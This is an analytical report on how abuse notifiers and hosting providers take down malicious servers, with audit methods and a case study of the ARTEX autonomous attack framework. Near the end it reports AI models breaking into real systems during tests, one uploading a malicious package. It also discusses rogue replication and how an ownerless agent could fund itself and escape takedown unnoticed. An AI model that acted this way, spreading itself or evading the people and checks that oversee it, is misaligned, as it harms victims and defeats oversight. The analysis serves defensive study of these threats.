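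Operators also divide work between models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies for its workers, and a third to make pictures. The virologists' platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Each developer therefore saw only part of the operation, and the evidence that would have convinced a host to act could have been in another company's records.

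Relays cause a different problem, because the developer sees the relay's address rather than the user's. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, according to Anthropic. Its customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If one of them had been running a malicious agent, Anthropic could have read the agent's requests but might not have been able to find the server it ran on.

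A host can therefore infer very little when a developer sends no warning. To find agents that run on other models, the host still needs its own traffic records and reports from outsiders such as honeypot operators.

### What a report to a host should contain

No standard form for these reports seems to be in general use. A developer could start with the basics of any abuse report, including the IP address, exact times and a contact, and add:

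- the machine's role, such as running the agent, relaying its traffic or being its target
- how the developer got the address (from a connection, a tool call or generated code) and how it confirmed it
- what the agent did, described so that the host can check it in its own records
- whether the customer is probably the culprit or a victim
- whether the host may contact the customer, and from what date
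- the action requested, such as saving evidence or suspending the server

Suppose an AI developer reports that an agent on a rented server guessed passwords on 600 machines between 14:02 and 14:40 UTC. The host can check this against its own traffic records, without seeing the agent's prompts. If the records contain connections to hundreds of remote-login services at that time, the host can suspend the server under its ordinary rule against password guessing, without deciding whether the attacker was a person or a program.

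An agent that has only rented servers and copied itself is a harder case, because its traffic may look normal. The developer would have to supply more of what it saw, such as the commands that made the copies. The developer could also ask the host to save the server's logs before the host questions the customer.

The workload should be manageable. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, about 16 a week, which is far fewer than the botnet controllers Spamhaus finds in a day. Some of those accounts probably had no server to report. An employee could check each case from a developer like Anthropic before sending a report. Developers can also afford to cover a host's legal costs if a report is wrong, so hosts would have good reason to accept them as trusted notifiers.

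Sharing indicators quickly matters more than sharing many of them. The Russian group that Anthropic described used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, then put the new version on disposable servers. Hashes and addresses from such a group may be useful for only hours, so a quarterly or annual report can't replace a message to the host.

The host should tell the developer what it found, what it did and when. Without that reply, the developer can count only the accounts it banned. The host should also check whether the same customer rents other servers, because agents on those servers may use another company's model.

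## Measuring how much takedown depends on intermediaries

AI developers count banned accounts, takedown firms count removed pages and abuse.ch counts dead links. These totals can include abuse that would have ended anyway. A funder judging a notifier needs to know how many removals would never have happened without it, and how many would have happened anyway, but later.

### The counterfactual test

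Suppose a notifier finds 200 malicious sites and reports 100 of them, chosen at random. After a week, 70 of the reported sites and 50 of the unreported ones are gone. The notices therefore account for 20 of the 70 removals, or 29%, and a notifier that claimed all 70 would overstate its effect by a factor of 3.5.

This makes a large difference to a budget. Suppose reporting 10,000 such sites costs €200,000 and leads to 7,000 removals, of which only 2,000 are additional. Each additional removal then costs €100, whereas dividing the total by all 7,000 removals gives €29.

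Notices can also speed up removals that would have happened anyway. Suppose each group has 100 sites, and within a week 50 of the unreported sites disappear, after four days on average, and 70 of the reported ones, after two. Over that week, the unreported sites are online for a total of 550 days and the reported ones for 350, so the notices cut the time online by 36%. For phishing, where hours matter, time online is a better measure than the number of sites removed.

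A test like this withholds only one notifier's reports, so some of the 50 sites that notifier left unreported may have disappeared because another notifier reported them. The result measures the effect of one more report and probably understates how much hosts depend on notifiers as a group. Measuring that directly would require asking all notifiers to stop reporting.

### What a Dutch host did with 1.3 million reports

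Bijmans and colleagues could see which abuse reports a host passed on to its customers because Dutch fiscal investigators had raided the company in September 2020 and copied its customer database and two abuse mailboxes. The researchers found 1,309,540 reports from 9,594 senders over nine years, but they had no unreported sites for comparison.

The host passed on 2.6% of the reports, a share called the client notification rate. Copyright complaints made up 77% of the total, and the host ignored nearly all of them. Without copyright, the rate was 9.7%. It varied enormously with the sender:

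| Reporter | Subject | Share passed on | Share for the whole category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Botnet controllers | 84% | 11% |
| Spamhaus | Scanning and comment spam | 83% | 4% |
| Netcraft | Phishing | 72% | 9% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% | 19% |
| PhishLabs | Phishing | 54% | 9% |
| Meldpunt Kinderporno, the Dutch hotline | Child sexual abuse images | 24% | 46% |
| Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline | Child sexual abuse images | 16% | 46% |
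| Notifiers using the host's takedown portal | Child sexual abuse images | 94% | 46% |

The categories in the last column are broader than the subjects. One covers both botnet controllers and denial-of-service attacks, and another covers phishing, malware and password guessing.

Automated reports were the least effective. At least 57,562 came from Fail2Ban, a tool that sends abuse reports after failed logins, and they rarely led to action. One honeypot operator reported comment spam 30,467 times without getting a response.

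Spamhaus had an advantage because it could widen a listing until the host's other customers lost their email. Netcraft and PhishLabs couldn't do that, but they checked their reports carefully and included plenty of detail. The host didn't trust Netcraft on every subject, though, and had a mail folder named "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop" that contained 2,653 messages.

The two hotlines don't fit the pattern. They are well known and report the most serious kind of abuse, yet the host passed on less than a quarter of their reports. The host later opened a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports filed there led to a prompt notification. CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, kept sending email and got more than 38,000 automatic replies asking it to use the website.

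This suggests using the host's preferred form can matter more than being a respected sender. But the Dutch government was also pressuring hosts at the time, and Bijmans and colleagues think this pressure led to the portal. Notification rates for the whole category rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, so the portal's 94% comes partly from a period when the host was taking these reports more seriously anyway.

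### What the Dutch records can't show

The company had appeared on lists of the worst hosts since the early 2010s. A more conscientious host would presumably read more reports from strangers, which would narrow the gap between Spamhaus and other reporters. Bijmans and colleagues are very reluctant to generalise from this company.

Passing on a report also might not lead to a takedown, because the customer might ignore it or the page might already be gone. The host took a median of 68 hours to notify customers about malware, phishing and password guessing. The median phishing site in *7 Days Later* lasted about five and a half hours, so some of the host's phishing notifications probably concerned pages that were already offline.

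The method for linking reports to notifications can credit too many reports. When the researchers couldn't match a notification to a report directly, they credited every report from the previous two weeks that mentioned the same IP address. They linked one notification to 1,575 automated spam reports from a single day. If Netcraft and a Fail2Ban user had both reported a server, both could get credit even if the host had read only Netcraft's email.

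The same method penalizes reporters who repeat themselves, because a report that arrived after the host had written to the customer generally counted as ignored unless the host wrote again. One system, for example, sent the same report about a denial-of-service attack every 15 seconds.

The researchers found no matching report for 3,120 of the 9,227 notifications, about a third. Staff may have deleted the report or taken it by phone, but the host may also have noticed some of the abuse on its own.

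The biggest problem is that reporters differed in several ways at once. Spamhaus had more power over the host than a Fail2Ban user and probably had better evidence. The records aren't enough to separate the effects of these advantages, or to show what would have happened to the same server if someone else had reported it.

### Experiments that left some sites unreported

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting websites that distributed malware led to faster cleanup. They used sites that people had submitted to StopBadware, an anti-malware nonprofit, in autumn 2011. Within a day of a detailed report, 32% of sites were clean, compared with 13% of unreported sites. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

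Reports with only a minimal description worked about as well as no report. A second notice from another source didn't help either, so a funder who pays two notifiers to report the same sites may get little from the second.

StopBadware claimed a 67% takedown rate for its reports, according to Help Net Security's *Best practices for reporting malware*. If the 45% from the experiment also applied to those sites, about two-thirds of the takedowns would have happened without StopBadware.

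Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether it matters who sends the report. They used a private list of websites hacked by the Asprox botnet, which nobody had yet reported from that list. They randomly assigned 486 sites to four groups:

- no report (246 sites)
- a report from an unknown researcher with a Gmail address (80)
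- a report from Delft University of Technology (78)
- a report from StopBadware (82)

Each report went to both the host and the site's owner. The text was the same except for the sender and a link to cleaning advice.

Asprox changed its methods during the experiment, so the researchers analysed the sites from December 2014 and January 2015 separately. Reports clearly helped in both months:

| Group | Clean after 16 days, December | Clean after 16 days, January |
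|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% of 17 | 26% of 229 |
| Unknown researcher | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 48% of 62 |

StopBadware did best in December, but its lead could easily have been chance. In January there was almost no difference between it and the unknown researcher.

The largest experiment is in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues, 2024). Clickbait PDFs are documents that criminals upload to other people's websites so that they appear in search results and lead visitors to phishing or malware. The researchers took 799,930 links to such files and split the domains hosting the files into two groups. They reported 8,843 domains three times during December 2022 and the other 8,842 only at the end of the month. By then, 29.6% of the PDFs in the first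 group were offline, compared with 6.1% in the second.

The counterfactual test gives very different answers for these experiments:

| Experiment | Gone without a report | Gone with a report | Share of removals that reports explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore, after 1 day | 13% | 32% | 59% |
| Vasek and Moore, after 16 days | 45% | 62% | 27% |
| Çetin and colleagues, December 2014, after 16 days | 35% | 72% | 51% |
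| Çetin and colleagues, January 2015, after 16 days | 26% | 47% | 45% |
| Stivala and colleagues, after 30 days | 6% | 30% | About 80% |

Reports account for a larger share of takedowns when the abuse would otherwise last a long time. The average clickbait PDF stayed online for about five months, so few PDFs disappeared on their own during the experiment. In the study by Vasek and Moore, the share attributable to reports fell by more than half between the first day and the sixteenth because many unreported sites were eventually cleaned up too. These percentages therefore can't be applied to URLhaus's 3.18 million takedowns.

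The clickbait result may understate how effective reports were, because one provider could manage domains in both groups, and a report about one domain might have led it to clean up the others. The number of PDFs fell sharply in the first days while the number of affected domains fell more slowly, which suggests that a few providers with very many files accounted for much of the early drop.

### Studies of what another report adds

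Reports may add very little when the recipients already know about the abuse. *INFERMAL* reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. These domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains it hadn't reported.

But all of the domains came from well-known phishing feeds, and registrars may have subscribed to those feeds or received reports from others. The comparison also included only domains that a registrar or registry disabled within a month, so it tested whether reports made removals faster and couldn't detect an increase in their number. Nor does it show that registrars don't need notifiers, since somebody had to find the domains and put them in the feeds.

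Publicly listing abuse may itself speed up its removal. Çetin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Zeus malware controllers, in which those on public lists disappeared 2.8 times faster than those known only to a private company. The researchers didn't choose at random which controllers to publish, so the public ones may simply have been easier to find and remove.

*ReDence* (2026) describes an AI system for finding scam sites. The system's developers reported all 4,042 scam sites they had confirmed, which left no comparison group and makes the results hard to interpret. Over seven days, the share offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, or by about 950 sites. Of the 71 providers that received reports, 26 confirmed that the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 sites, 18 only acknowledged receipt and 27 didn't respond.

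Those 583 confirmations are better evidence than a takedown total alone, because the companies that removed the sites credited the reports. But "contributed" could mean that the report was one of several. The remaining 370 or so sites may have disappeared because of the reports or for other reasons, such as the criminals having finished with them.

### Whether removal solves the problem

After the clickbait experiment, 97% of the websites in the reported group served PDFs that the researchers hadn't seen before. About 7% of the recipients removed only the files named in the email and ignored the longer list in the attachment. Stivala and colleagues concluded that reports reduced the number of files at a given moment but didn't make the sites more secure.

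In *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed people at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries. Most of them regularly handled reports and accepted that they should remove phishing or malware, but they considered the security of a website's software to be the customer's job. Low hosting fees and large numbers of hacked sites gave them little reason to do more.

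A notifier can therefore pass the counterfactual test every month with the same websites. If criminals upload ten new files each time the host deletes ten, each deletion is real but the number of malicious files doesn't fall. An audit should count both the sites taken down and those that come back.

### Why reputation mattered at one host and not in the experiment

The sender seemed to matter more than almost anything else at the Dutch host, but made no measurable difference in the experiment by Çetin and colleagues. Both results can be right because "reputation" means something different in each case.

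The experiment tested the effect of the sender's name and email address. All three senders provided the same detailed evidence. None had a history of sending accurate reports or threatened consequences, and the recipients didn't know them personally. At the Dutch host, by contrast, Spamhaus and Netcraft had sent reports for years, and the unknown senders were often automated systems that sent brief, repetitive complaints.

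The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 80 sites in each reported group but had to split them between two months. By a rough calculation of the 95% margin of error, StopBadware's true advantage over the unknown researcher could have been as large as 17 percentage points in January and more than 30 in December.

Some details in the Dutch records suggest that power over the host mattered most. Level 3, the network whose connection the host may have feared losing, forwarded individuals' complaints about breaches of its usage policy. These led to 93 notifications, at least 35 of them about spam, but the host often ignored complaints that individuals sent directly.

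Cloudflare, by contrast, forwarded more than 30,000 copyright complaints. The host followed up those from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation that might sue, and ignored others. Cloudflare's involvement doesn't seem to have made the host more likely to respond.

Other studies also find good results for senders with power or established relationships, but most lack a randomized comparison. *Remedying Web Hijacking* examined 760,935 hacked-website incidents that Google identified in 2014 and 2015. Contacting the site's owner directly made a cleanup over 50% more likely. Google can warn visitors away from a site or lower its position in search results, so owners have strong reasons to respond. But the owners Google could reach directly may already have looked after their sites better.

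In another project that Çetin and colleagues describe, researchers worked with national response teams, Shadowserver and equipment makers to warn about misconfigured time servers that attackers used to amplify floods of traffic. The number of these servers fell by 92% in three months, but there was no control group, and publicity about the attacks probably prompted some of the repairs. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of large notification campaigns, also describes Shadowserver's network of trusted contacts as useful, mainly because it helps messages reach the right people.

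In the Asprox experiment, 173 of the 240 messages to site owners bounced, but only one message to a host did. A trusted contact may therefore help because the message arrives, even if the recipient doesn't care who sent it.

An impressive name alone probably does little for a new notifier. The notifier should first send detailed evidence to a working address, in the form the host prefers. If the host ignores such reports, the notifier may do better to pass the evidence to an organisation that the host can't safely ignore. Bijmans and colleagues give similar advice to people who would otherwise report abuse individually.

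### Other reasons why sites disappear

Hosts find some abuse themselves. The Dutch company's monitoring detected large floods of outgoing traffic, which could have disrupted its own network. Bijmans and colleagues found four customers that the company had terminated for abuse, all for denial-of-service attacks. A host like this depends much less on notifiers to detect these attacks than to detect a botnet controller that sends little traffic.

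Payment and identity checks can end an account before anyone reports it. If a criminal pays with a stolen card, the host may cancel the server when the card's owner disputes the charge. None of these studies measured how often that happens. For domains, *INFERMAL* suggests that checks at sign-up matter. Other things being equal, registrars that verified contact details before a purchase had 70% fewer malicious registrations, and those that accepted cryptocurrency had 30% more. These are correlations, and the registrars may have differed in ways the model left out. If the checks do keep criminals out, takedown totals don't include the abuse they prevent.

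Police can stop abuse that has continued despite years of reports. One customer of the Dutch host ran several image-hosting sites that drew 585 reports of child sexual abuse material in four years. The host passed most of the reports on to the customer, who acted quickly, so the hotlines could have counted hundreds of successes. But the abuse continued until law enforcement forced the host to shut down the website.

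Criminals also end some attacks themselves. The DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* notes that attackers sometimes dismantle a phishing or malware site after only two hours. In the Asprox experiment, the criminals ended an advertising fraud while the researchers were watching. The old links then returned error messages, but the same hacked websites began sending visitors to dating and diet scams through new links. A notifier that tested only the original links would have recorded successful takedowns.

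Finding out who acted is easier for domains than for servers. The DNS Research Federation checks public registration records for a "client hold" status, which a registrar sets, or a "server hold" status, which a registry sets. By November 2024 it had found one of these statuses within 24 hours for just under 10% of reports. Registrars accounted for over 75% of these cases and registries for about 20%.

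The first version of the system didn't count removals by hosts, so those figures don't measure the share of all abuse that disappeared. It also counted expired domains as removed by the registrar, even though the criminal may just not have renewed them.

### How to audit a notifier

A funder can run the counterfactual test on a notifier without stopping its work. It needs the notifier's cooperation, a few hundred cases and somebody independent to check the results:

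1. Decide what counts as one case, such as a server or a phishing page, so that duplicate links and repeated notices don't inflate the total.
2. Confirm that each site is malicious and still online just before the test.
3. Assign each case at random to an immediate report or a delayed one, and keep the delayed cases out of public feeds until their turn comes.
4. Check every site hourly on the first day and then daily for a month, from several countries and types of device.
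5. Record any sign of who acted, such as a registrar's hold or a host's suspension page.
6. Report the delayed cases as soon as the delay ends.
7. Compare the two groups at the end of the delay, including sites that are still online, and calculate both the extra removals and the time online that the reports prevented.

The third step is the most delicate because delay leaves people exposed. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends waiting until the end of a study to notify the control group, on the grounds that earlier notices would have made it impossible to tell what caused the repairs. Its authors considered the risk of waiting minor for the online advertising vulnerabilities they studied. For a malicious server, the delay should be much shorter, perhaps a day or two for a hacked site that isn't actively harming visitors.

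Some reports should never be delayed, including those about child sexual abuse material, attacks in progress and phishing pages that are collecting passwords. A notifier can still run a useful experiment on phishing reports by sending them all immediately, for example half by email and half through the host's web form. This would show which method works better, but not how many pages would have disappeared without a report. An accident can sometimes help estimate that number. If a notifier's email system failed for a day while its detection kept working, an auditor could compare the pages found that day with those found the day before.

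Reports about one group can also affect the other. According to the ad-tech study, a company in the control group may ask its business partners to fix a problem, which spoils the comparison. With hosting, a report about one server may lead the host to inspect the customer's other servers. The auditor can reduce this risk by assigning whole hosts to groups instead of single sites, or by putting all of a customer's servers in the same group if the customer can be identified from outside.

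Assigning whole hosts creates another difficulty, because some hosts clean up far more of their infected sites than others. In the Asprox experiment, the American host InMotion cleaned up every infected site, while the French host OVH cleaned up only about a fifth. If chance put these two hosts in different groups, the result would mostly measure the difference between the companies. The auditor should therefore include many hosts, or report immediately to each host in some weeks and with a delay in others.

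An audit needs more sites to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in removals from 50% to 70%, it needs roughly 90 sites in each group. For a rise from 50% to 55%, it needs about 1,600 in each. Both numbers go up if the auditor assigns whole hosts to the groups instead of individual sites.

An audit's results also depend on which hosts it covers. In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied malware links that StopBadware had shared with hosts that asked for them. Like Shadowserver's subscribers, these hosts are probably the more careful companies, so a funder would learn little from an audit limited to them about the hosts that cause the most trouble.

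An auditor should also check for wrongful removals, which look like successes in a takedown total. In an experiment that Çetin and colleagues summarise, researchers hacked websites they had set up themselves and reported them to the hosting companies. About half of the hosts took action. The researchers also sent false reports, and three of 22 hosts suspended an account without any real evidence. A notifier with influence over hosts could easily cause wrongful suspensions like these by mistake.

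Outside measurements will leave some removals unexplained, so the auditor should ask several hosts for their tickets on a random sample of cases. A ticket shows when the host first learned of the abuse, from whom, and what it did. If the host had already suspended the server because it was paid for with a stolen credit card, or was already working on another notifier's report, the removal shouldn't count toward the notifier's effect. If the notifier's report came first and the host acted within the hour, the funder has good evidence that the report led to the removal. The funder can estimate how long the server would otherwise have stayed online only from the delayed group.

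## Testing the system on autonomous AI software

An audit of this kind covers only abuse that a notifier has already found. How the system would cope with a new kind of software depends on five questions:

1. Does the software do something that a sensor records, such as trying to log in to a honeypot?
2. Does anyone have a fingerprint that identifies it?
3. Does it fit a category of report that notifiers already send?
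4. Does the report reach a company that can act?
5. Does that company have grounds to act?

A host can sometimes suspend the software's server even when the software fails the second question, because the host can act on password guessing without knowing which program is responsible. But without a fingerprint for the software, nobody can count its copies or find the ones that haven't attacked anyone yet.

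### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a language model splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX connects to outside models, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, because it has none of its own. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators analysed, so American developers' logs would show only part of what the attackers did.

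| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | The developer publishes ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| August | Earliest known criminal use |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws it from GitHub |
| 3–4 November | Censys counts 1,465 exposed copies |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX |
| 25 November | Shadowserver publishes scan results for 15 such programs |
| 5 December | The FBI warns about the whole class and lists 102 IP addresses |

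Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A Chinese group also used it to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise, in an operation that involved more than 2,250 cloud customers. The FBI says the group gained access to those cloud customers, but *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports only attempts to sign in. In another campaign, attackers targeted over 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

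In the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and supervised the attacks. ARTEX therefore shows how notifiers handle software that works by itself between instructions, but not how they would handle software that nobody controls.

### ARTEX is easy to see

Operators control ARTEX through a web page, called a console, on a server they run themselves. Consoles don't have to be reachable from the public internet, but thousands were. Every build has the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). This makes it unusually easy for scanners to identify the consoles.

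The number of consoles a scan finds still depends heavily on the fingerprint used. Censys found the 1,465 consoles reported in Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) by searching for the page title together with other features of the page. According to Alum's *Artex AI attack consoles* (2026), another scanning company, Hunt.io, found about 1,300 by title but only 19 by searching for encryption certificates issued in the name "ARTEX". Someone who searched only for the certificates would have concluded that ARTEX was rare.

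Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports roughly 4,200 exposed copies of the 15 programs on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Most of the increase came from PentestCode, which tripled to over 600 copies. One person could have installed it on hundreds of servers, or the scan could have changed in what it recognised, so the one-day jump is poor evidence of hundreds of new attackers. ARTEX made up around 70% of the exposed copies on most days.

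ARTEX's attacks are also noisy. The FBI warns that the traffic may trigger alerts but that an attack can be over before defenders respond. The intruders sometimes also installed ordinary remote-control tools, including AdaptixC2, and scanners were already looking for AdaptixC2 servers.

Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses that it had fingerprinted as running AI attack programs. That is about 2% of the copies online on 23 November, and a smaller share of all the copies online at some point in those two weeks. The rest may also have been used in attacks, because an operator who chooses targets carefully has no reason to contact a honeypot, and an attack may come from a different address than the console's.

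One of Amazon's honeypots, or decoy systems, posed as a server that offers tools to AI agents. Some of its fake tools appeared to provide cloud passwords. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one visitor chose the password tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, tested the passwords within ten seconds, and then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a syntax error.

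ARTEX therefore passes the first two questions easily, but the fingerprint came late. Censys made its count about 100 days after the release. The data for an earlier count existed, because researchers who later searched old web crawls found a few new consoles appearing each week in August. Notifiers could probably shorten this delay by installing each new attack program when it is published and recording how it responds, instead of waiting for the first victims.

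### An informational row in a long file

Shadowserver reports the consoles it finds to network owners in its Device Identification Report. The Amsterdam hosting company with 304 rows would have found an ARTEX console among the 300 rows about routers and cameras that it had sorted to the bottom. If it had stopped receiving that report, it would have missed the console.

The low rating is defensible because security teams use these programs on their own systems. But they use Cobalt Strike and Sliver the same way, and Shadowserver has a separate report for those. A similar report for AI attack programs would make the rows harder to overlook without accusing anyone.

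Addresses that attack the honeypots go into other reports, with a label naming the AI program. Some of these reports, including the one on password guessing, are rated CRITICAL. A host should therefore check every console address against that day's honeypot reports. It should investigate at once if the machine also guessed passwords, but a console alone is a reason to ask the customer about it.

Hosts that don't subscribe to Shadowserver depend on a national response team to pass these reports on. But the consoles were concentrated enough that two well-prepared emails could have covered 44% of those Censys found. About 650 of the 1,465 were on identically configured servers in two blocks, 493 of them on the network of a company called PEG Tech. Censys took this as a sign that someone was renting servers in bulk and installing ARTEX from a template. It didn't accuse the hosting companies of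 running the consoles.

The FBI published its list of 102 addresses mainly for possible victims, rather than hosts, to search for in their records and perhaps block. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the bureau's warning that cloud companies reassign addresses, so readers should check the list against current data first. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI also published a machine-readable file. A host could compare that file with its own address ranges in minutes, but it would need exact times to identify the customers.

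A daily report would often come too late for the first victim, since some ARTEX attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The report can still protect later victims, because attackers often keep using the same infrastructure. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion that used another of these programs.

### What a host can do about a console

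Running a penetration-testing program isn't illegal in itself, and most hosts' terms probably allow it, so the grounds for action come from how the customer uses it. If the server has attacked strangers' systems, the host can apply its ordinary rules against password guessing or break-ins. If the server has only a console, the host can ask whose systems the customer is testing and request the written permission.

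A real tester should have the document ready and be able to provide it quickly. The request would be especially reasonable for a customer with several hundred identical consoles. A security firm with a good reason for renting that many servers should be able to explain it within a day.

A student trying the program on a second server of his own has no contract to show. Suspending him would be a mistake, and there may be many like him. Within ten weeks, ARTEX had around 1,500 to 2,000 stars on GitHub, which are a rough measure of interest, and most people who try a popular free program aren't criminals. This is a good reason to ask the customer first, and to suspend the server immediately only when there is evidence of an attack.

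### No clear evidence that hosts removed consoles

The developer removed the program himself on 8 October, although The Hacker News's headline calls this a takedown. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, he said criminals had abused it and denied responsibility for their actions. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November people had copied it there more than 6,900 times. Researchers counted 8,427 addresses with a console between June and late November, and 7,596 of these first appeared after the developer withdrew the program.

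About 4,200 of the consoles were online in the final week, so roughly half had disappeared. The median console stayed reachable for eight days. Hosts may have removed some of them, but the published figures don't include reasons. Operators often switch servers off themselves, for example when a tester finishes a job or someone loses interest in ARTEX after a week. Other operators may have put the console behind a password-protected network.

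The eight-day median is also hard to interpret. Many consoles were new and still running when the count ended, so their full lifetimes would have been longer. Researchers also counted addresses, so a console that moved to another server was recorded as one disappearance and one new console.

The official announcements don't help either. The Hacker News reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, responded to "numerous" incidents involving these programs, but CISA gave no count and described work with victims, not hosts. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December notice.

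A fairly simple experiment could test whether notifying hosts speeds up takedowns. Censys or Shadowserver could check the 650 clustered consoles every day and email the two hosts about half of them, chosen at random by block. If the reported blocks emptied sooner than the others, the emails were probably the reason. The hosts could also say whether they had suspended anyone. Until then, the evidence shows at most that notifiers found ARTEX and told some network owners about it.

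### Break-ins during developers' own tests

ARTEX's operators meant to break in, but in 2026 AI models also broke into systems when the people running them had intended only a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

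Other developers had similar accidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Hosting notifiers can't be credited with discovering these break-ins, or blamed for missing them, without knowing who noticed first. Outside detection worked if a victim or the software repository complained before the developer knew, but outside sensors may have contributed nothing if the developer found the break-ins in its own logs. Anthropic's disclosure of the cases doesn't show who noticed first, because the company that announces an incident isn't always the one that discovered it.

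The answers to the five questions are mixed here. A malicious package is ordinary malware, so a repository can scan for and remove it. A break-in at a single company leaves traces mainly in that company's records, and a honeypot elsewhere would record nothing. The last two questions are easy to answer because the traffic comes from a developer or its cloud provider. A victim who complained would soon reach someone with the authority to stop the test.

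### What an agent without an owner would need

Nobody could make that phone call about an agent that has no owner. It might have escaped from a developer, or somebody might have deliberately released and abandoned it. Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for the scenario in which such agents spread by themselves.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to AI agents spreading on a large scale. Black and colleagues (2025), at Britain's AI Security Institute, built *RepliBench*, a set of tests covering four abilities an agent would need to spread: getting resources, obtaining a copy of the model, installing it on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The models they tested could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping themselves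 running. Models have improved greatly since then, so those failures are weak evidence of what an agent could do now, but an agent would still need the same four abilities.

The agent has to deal with a company to meet each need. It has to rent a server from a host and pay through a bank, a card company or a cryptocurrency exchange. It also needs a language model to make its decisions. If it buys access from a developer, the developer can see its requests and cut it off. If it runs its own copy of a large model, it needs expensive hardware. For example, eight graphics processors at €2 an hour each cost about €11,700 a month, compared with €20 for a basic server. A small model would cost far less but be less capable.

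### Two agents compared

Suppose two AI agents without owners rent servers from the same host. The first pays its bills by breaking into computers and defrauding people. The second pays with money it already has or earns by selling ordinary services, and it does no harm that others can see.

| Question | Criminal agent | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sensor record it? | Often, because it has to contact victims | Probably not |
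| Does a fingerprint exist? | Perhaps for its attack tools | Only if it runs a known program that scanners can reach |
| Does a category fit? | Yes, such as phishing or password guessing | No |
| Does a report reach the host? | Often | Nobody has a reason to send one |
| Does the host have grounds to act? | Yes | Few, unless the account details are false |

Notifiers would probably catch the criminal agent's servers about as often as they catch a human criminal's, and they would treat them the same way. A bank's takedown firm would get the fake login page removed, the host would close the account, and everyone would close their tickets. Any copies of the agent at other hosts would keep running, and none of the reports would record that the culprit was a program. That omission hardly matters to the victims, but anyone trying to learn whether such agents exist would be missing the most important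 fact.

An AI agent that pays for its hosting and harms nobody meets almost none of the criteria for a takedown. This isn't necessarily a fault, because people built the system to deal with harm and a host shouldn't remove customers who have done nothing wrong. But the agent may not stay harmless, and by the time it attacks somebody, it might have copies on many servers.

### Whether the need for money would expose it

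The best reason for optimism is that the second agent may be hard to sustain. It has to earn money every month, but it can't simply open a bank account or sign a contract because it isn't a legal person. Crime may then be its easiest source of income. Clymer and colleagues estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Fraud on that scale produces victims who complain. If each fraud has an independent 1% chance of leading the host to act against the server, the chance that the host acts at least once over 200 frauds is 87%.

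An agent that steals what it needs has to interact with strangers, some of whom will be defenders. ARTEX provides a real example, although people were behind it. Amazon found that groups were using ARTEX agents to steal keys for AI models, then using the keys to pay for the models that ran further thefts. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that between 3 October and 5 November the company's decoys received requests containing the agents' working notes. As Baba Aissa (2026) put it in *Pirater pour survivre*, the agents had in effect described their attacks to Amazon.

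The counterargument is that an agent may not need to commit crimes to fund itself. Language models can already do paid programming and writing, and customers who buy such work online often know little about who did it. An agent might also start with money somebody gave it. In either case, its server would look like those of thousands of small businesses, with regular payments, modest traffic and no complaints.

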